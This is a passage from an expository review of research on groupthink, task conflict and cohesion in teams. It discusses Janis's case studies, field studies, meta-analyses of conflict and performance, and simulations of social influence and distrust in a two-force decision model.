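Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, set out the theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised it in 1982. Groupthink occurs when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. Janis thought the main cause was cohesion, the members' attachment to the group, but that cohesion alone was not enough. The danger was greatest if the group was also cut off from outside advice, had a leader who pushed a favourite option, lacked a set procedure for comparing options, or faced a threat with little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

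Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think that the group cannot fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and see their opponents as weak or stupid. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence as agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest.

Janis drew his evidence from case studies of American policy, including the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted these with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Many of the advisers in the missile crisis had also advised Kennedy on the Bay of Pigs eighteen months earlier, but Kennedy had changed the procedure by bringing in outside experts, splitting the advisers into subgroups and staying away from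 some meetings. The comparison therefore supports procedure more strongly than cohesion as the cause of the different outcomes.

Janis chose the cases knowing how they had turned out, which makes it easy to find symptoms of groupthink in the failures. Tetlock and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992) by having raters code historians' accounts of the decisions with a standard set of descriptions. The ratings largely agreed with Janis about which groups had shown groupthink. Faulty structure and procedure predicted groupthink, but cohesion and outside threat did not. Kramer (1998) reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using newly released records and argued that the presidents' political calculations explained much of what Janis had attributed to group pressure.

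Experiments support the same conclusion. Flowers (1977) trained some team leaders to announce their own solution early and others to hold back and invite discussion. Teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members already knew one another made no difference. Esser's 1998 review of 25 years of research still found better experimental support for an effect of directive leadership than for an effect of cohesion.

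The weak step in Janis's theory is therefore the claim that cohesion creates pressure to agree. People who like one another may find it easier to disagree, and a group of strangers may give in to a domineering chair. These doubts about cohesion do not count against the two-force model, because in that model pressure to agree produces groupthink whatever its source. However, a cohesive team does not necessarily have a high βJ.

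### Studies that found a best middle level

Later researchers measured disagreement directly. They distinguished task conflict (disagreement about the content and goals of the work) from relationship conflict (personal friction).

De Dreu (2006), in *When Too Little or Too Much Hurts*, found in a first study that teams with moderate task conflict were more innovative than teams with low or high task conflict. A second study found the same pattern for task conflict but not for relationship conflict, and traced the benefit to members solving problems together. But moderate task conflict also made teams less likely to reach their short-term goals. Teams that explore more get less done in the short term, so the best amount of conflict depends on the team's purpose, much as it depended on the deadline in the simulations.

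In *Task conflict and team creativity*, Farh, Lee and Farh (2010) studied 71 information technology project teams in Greater China. The details below come from a summary published by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2012). The teams belonged to one division of a large multinational. Their 422 members rated how often they disagreed about the task, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the project managers rated the teams' creativity. Creativity rose with disagreement up to a rating of 2.8 and then fell.

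The curve appeared only among teams that had completed less than the sample average of 57.6 per cent of their project. Their creativity peaked at a conflict rating of about 2.6. Among teams further along, conflict and creativity were unrelated. This fits the idea behind Human Group Optimization, in which members disagree freely at first and converge later. However, the early and late teams were different teams, and the peak among the early teams comes from only part of a sample of 71.

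A curve in such data is also easy to overinterpret. Researchers usually test for a curve by adding the squared conflict score to a regression. Simonsohn (2018) showed in *Two Lines* that this test often indicates a peak where the true relationship only levels off. To show a decline, a study needs enough teams with conflict scores beyond the peak, but few teams report disagreeing almost all the time.

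The apparent effect of task conflict also depends on who judges the team's performance. Bang and Park (2015), in *The double-edged sword of task conflict*, studied 153 teams with 5,579 employees at a South Korean manufacturer. Task conflict had a curved relationship with the teams' actual performance, but a straight, negative one with perceived performance. It also went with better actual performance when the job was demanding and worse performance when it was not. *A Contingency Model of Top Management Teams' Task Conflict and Organizational-Level Outcomes*, by Kim, Atwater and colleagues, reports a curved relationship between conflict among senior managers and the performance of their firms.

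In other studies, the effect of dissent depended more on how the team received it than on how much there was. De Dreu and West (2001), in *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation*, studied a set of self-managed teams and a set of teams drawn from several departments. In both sets, teams in which a minority openly opposed the majority produced more innovations, but only if members took a large part in decisions. *We've got creative differences* reports a similar result for 55 design teams. Task conflict was associated with creativity only in teams with high "participative safety", where members felt safe to speak up and take part.

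These two results suggest why an average level of conflict predicts so little. A dissenter contributes to the joint solution only if someone else adopts the idea. In the two-force model, a dissenter at βJ = 1.0 nearly always gives in before winning a convert, so the disagreement rarely improves the solution. Participation and safety may make winning a convert more likely, although neither study measured that.

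Oh, Chung and Labianca (2004), in *Group Social Capital and Group Effectiveness*, mapped informal socialising in 77 teams from 11 Korean organisations. The most effective teams had moderately dense ties among their own members and ties to the leaders of other groups. Wise (2014), in *Can a Team Have Too Much Cohesion?*, also found that denser ties within a team helped up to a point and then became harmful. A team whose members socialise only with one another may miss ideas from outside, so the decline at high density could reflect isolation rather than pressure to agree.

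### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, and those on task conflict have changed their answer over time. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found an average correlation with team performance of −0.23 in 25 samples, against the hopeful view of the time that task conflict helps. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, found almost none, −0.01 in 95 samples. The newest meta-analysis, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, includes work found up to January 2023 and covers 17,667 teams. Its average is −0.09, which corresponds to less than 1 per cent of the differences in performance. (All these figures are corrected for imprecise measurement.)

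Yuan and colleagues also separated the studies by what they counted as performance.

| Measure of performance | Samples | Average correlation with task conflict | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness in meeting goals | 99 | −0.21 | −0.28 to −0.15 |
| Results in simulation exercises | 17 | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.08 |
| Grades of student teams | 44 | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.08 |
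| Innovativeness | 35 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.14 |
| Financial performance | 8 | 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.39 |
| Quality of decisions | 8 | 0.19 | −0.29 to 0.67 |

Conflict is associated with lower effectiveness and has no clear relationship with any other measure. Decision quality is the measure closest to the outcome scored in the two-force model, but the eight samples that used it are consistent with almost any relationship between conflict and decision quality.

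The average correlation can be close to zero even if a middle level is best, because the rise among teams below the peak can cancel the fall among teams above it. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80 per cent of settings, which is what one would see if some samples lay below a peak and others above it.

Another finding by Yuan and colleagues counts against this reading. If there were a common peak, more conflict should help in samples where teams disagree little and hurt where they disagree a lot. Instead, the correlation was more negative in samples with less conflict. Their equation gives about −0.24 for samples that average a quarter of the way up the conflict scale and about −0.09 for samples halfway up. On the same scale, the peak that Farh and colleagues found lies at 0.45. Yuan and colleagues suggest that teams used to disagreement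 learn to handle it. However, the pattern became too weak to distinguish from chance once they took other differences between the studies into account, so it neither refutes nor supports the middle-level hypothesis.

Some of the apparent harm from conflict may come from how researchers measure it. The average correlation between conflict and team performance was about −0.26 when members rated their own team's performance and −0.08 when someone else did. It was −0.17 when researchers measured both at the same time, but only −0.03 when they measured performance later. Members who know that a project is going badly probably remember more arguments, and people also have more to argue about when a project is failing.

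The wording of the questions also matters. Most studies use a questionnaire about conflict and disagreement in general. Studies that asked about debates and discussions instead had an average correlation of 0.17 with performance, although this difference also faded when Yuan and colleagues considered all the factors together. Debate is closer to exploration as defined in the models, and is less likely to include personal friction, which had an average correlation of −0.28 with performance. Results for task conflict were worse in samples where it was more closely correlated with relationship conflict, as de Wit and colleagues had also found.

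Cohesion seems better for teams than Janis's work suggests. Beal and colleagues (2003), in *Cohesion and Performance in Groups*, found a positive average relationship between cohesion and performance, which was stronger when performance was measured by members' behavior than by the group's results. But success also makes people like their team more. Mullen and Copper (1994) compared the two effects in studies that measured cohesion and performance more than once, and concluded that performance may affect cohesion more than cohesion affects performance.

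The results for ties within teams are also positive on average. In a meta-analysis of 37 studies of teams in natural settings, Balkundi and Harrison (2006) found that teams with denser ties reached their goals more often and were more committed to staying together. *How social network features and organizational structure impact team performance* points out that individual studies disagree. Its own simulations count agreement as success, and dense contact did well in most of them. However, a team that agreed on a bad decision, as the advisers who approved the Bay of Pigs invasion did, would also score highly on this measure.

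The averages for cohesion and density, like those for conflict, could hide a peak. But they do show that most teams in these studies were not so close that becoming closer went with worse results, because otherwise the averages would be negative.

### What cohesion and conflict stand for

None of these studies measured influence strength. Members who influence one another strongly soon agree, which reduces conflict, but conflict also depends on what members know and how long they have been working. In the two-force model, members agree easily when they know almost nothing, and also when they all understand the problem and have already solved it. Both groups would get the same low conflict score on a survey as a group that had agreed under pressure.

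Creativity could therefore peak at moderate conflict even if changing the amount of conflict had no effect on it. Capable teams may debate a moderate amount because their members have ideas, while weak teams either have nothing to discuss or quarrel because the work is failing. Managers' ratings may also be biased, since a manager who enjoys lively meetings could judge the team that holds them to be creative.

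To test the models in the field, researchers would have to vary only the pressure to agree. They could, for example, randomly assign teams either to collect written opinions before a discussion or to begin with the leader's view, and then have outsiders who had not seen the meetings judge the decisions.

### How much distrust a team can use

Simulations can vary influence directly. Massari, Giannoccaro and Carbone (2019), in *Are distrust relationships beneficial for group performance?*, used the two-force model to ask whether some distrust protects a team from agreeing too soon. In the model, trust draws a member towards a colleague's choice, while distrust, represented as negative influence between the two, pushes the member towards the opposite choice.

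Each group had 21 members and faced 15 decisions, with K between 1 and 7 and a payoff sensitivity of β′ = 3. Massari and colleagues varied the density of contact, the share of relationships marked by distrust, and βJ (on the divided scale of the later papers), and ran each combination 100 times. The next table averages their results over all densities and values of K. It gives the payoff of the majority decision as a share of the maximum, apparently on the stretched scale of the 2017 paper, where a random configuration scores only about 0.3.

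| βJ | Consensus without distrust | Payoff without distrust | Best share of distrust | Payoff at that share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.71 | none | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.96 | none | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 5% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 25% | 0.86 |

Without distrust, the groups again performed best under moderate social influence. On average, distrust improved performance only at the two higher strengths of influence, and too much of it reduced performance at every strength. When half of all relationships were distrustful, performance fell back to 0.71 even in the groups at βJ = 4. Massari and colleagues found the same trends at β′ = 10.

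The formula gives a simple reason for this pattern, though the paper does not spell it out. Suppose that a member has ten colleagues who all hold the same option. If the member trusts all ten, the pull towards that option is 10. If the member distrusts two of them, it is 8 − 2 = 6. In general, distrust in a share Z of relationships reduces the average pull from βJ to

βJ × (1 − 2Z)

At βJ = 4 and Z = 0.25, the pull is 2, and a member whose payoff would not change leaves a unanimous group about 54 times as readily as under full trust. At Z = 0.5, the pushes and pulls cancel, and the group loses the benefits of influence.

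In the model, distrust thus helps mostly by weakening influence indirectly. On average, the best groups with distrust did no better than trusting groups at βJ = 1, so a manager who can reduce the pressure directly has little reason to encourage distrust. Distrust did, however, recover most of the lost payoff in tightly connected groups. At βJ = 4, with 70 per cent of all possible contacts, distrust in 30 per cent of relationships raised the payoff from 0.68 to 0.94, compared with 0.96 for trusting groups with the same contacts at βJ = 1.

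Real distrust would probably do worse than the simulated kind. Massari and colleagues cite research linking distrust to withheld information, avoidance of contact and conflicts that become impossible to settle. Their simulated members have none of these problems. A distrustful member knows as much as before and still hears everyone's choices, but tends to choose the opposite.

Massari and colleagues compare the beneficial kind of distrust to appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's favoured plan. Appointing a devil's advocate is the more attractive practice, but the comparison is loose, because a devil's advocate gives reasons and then usually votes like everyone else, whereas a distrustful member in the model votes differently and gives no reasons. Whether the dissent is sincere also matters. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and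 Frey (2002) found that real disagreement and an appointed critic both reduced groups' preference for information that supported their first choice, but that real disagreement worked better.

### Whether to thin out contact

Based on the same simulations, Massari and colleagues advise designers of online group-decision platforms to limit the connections between users. This advice rests on results averaged over all four influence strengths, in which groups without distrust scored 0.85 at the lowest density and 0.81 at the highest. The results for each influence strength, averaged over K, give a different impression.

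| βJ | 10% of possible contacts | 30% | 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Nearly all the advantage of sparse contact occurs at βJ = 4. At the other strengths, density hardly matters, and at the best strength, βJ = 1, denser groups do slightly better. Even at βJ = 4, reducing contact from 70 to 10 per cent improves results less than reducing βJ to 1.

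Sparse groups probably avoid the worst results at βJ = 4 because they are not fully connected. In a group of 21 with a tenth of all possible contacts, each member has two contacts on average, and by chance two or three members have none. Influence alone therefore cannot make the group unanimous, and some members go on searching. Most organisations would not want to isolate people to preserve this variety.

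By contrast, Giannoccaro and colleagues found that denser contact helped in their 2018 study of changing landscapes, described earlier, in which larger teams did worse. When a team of eleven had all possible contacts instead of a third of them, its average payoff rose from 0.881 to 0.895 under mild changes and from 0.691 to 0.710 under large ones. Most of the gain came from raising contacts from one third to two thirds of the maximum, so a team need not connect every pair of members.

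The effect of contact density was largest on the most complex tasks, though not always. With K = 11, full contact raised the payoff from 0.713 to 0.768 when there were ten mild changes, but did not improve it when there were twenty large ones (0.498 against 0.491). Giannoccaro and colleagues suggest that teams facing the larger, more frequent changes had too little time to agree on anything. On nearly smooth landscapes with mild changes, density made no difference.

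They report almost all of these differences as highly significant, but they may be overconfident. Results on the complex landscapes had standard deviations of about 0.3. If these figures measure variation across the 300 runs, the difference in average results between two densities has a standard error of about 0.024. In that case, the gain of 0.055 is probably real, but the loss of 0.007 could easily be due to chance.

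The two papers are compatible because their teams had different problems. In the 2019 groups at βJ = 4, members already agreed too much, and more contact helped spread that agreement to everyone. The 2018 teams had a βJ of 0.5, low enough for members to leave an outdated solution, but they lacked a quick way to agree on a new one. More contact helps with this because a member who hears ten colleagues gets a more exact idea of where the team is heading than one who hears three. Before reducing contact, a manager would need to know whether the team is stuck on an old agreement or struggling to reach a new one.

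Both papers may also make dense contact look safer than it is, because extra colleagues add no pressure on the divided scale. On the 2015 scale, pressure would triple if a team went from a third of all possible contacts to all of them. Real teams may fall between the two scales, in which case a team could gain from denser contact if its members also found it easier to say no to one another.
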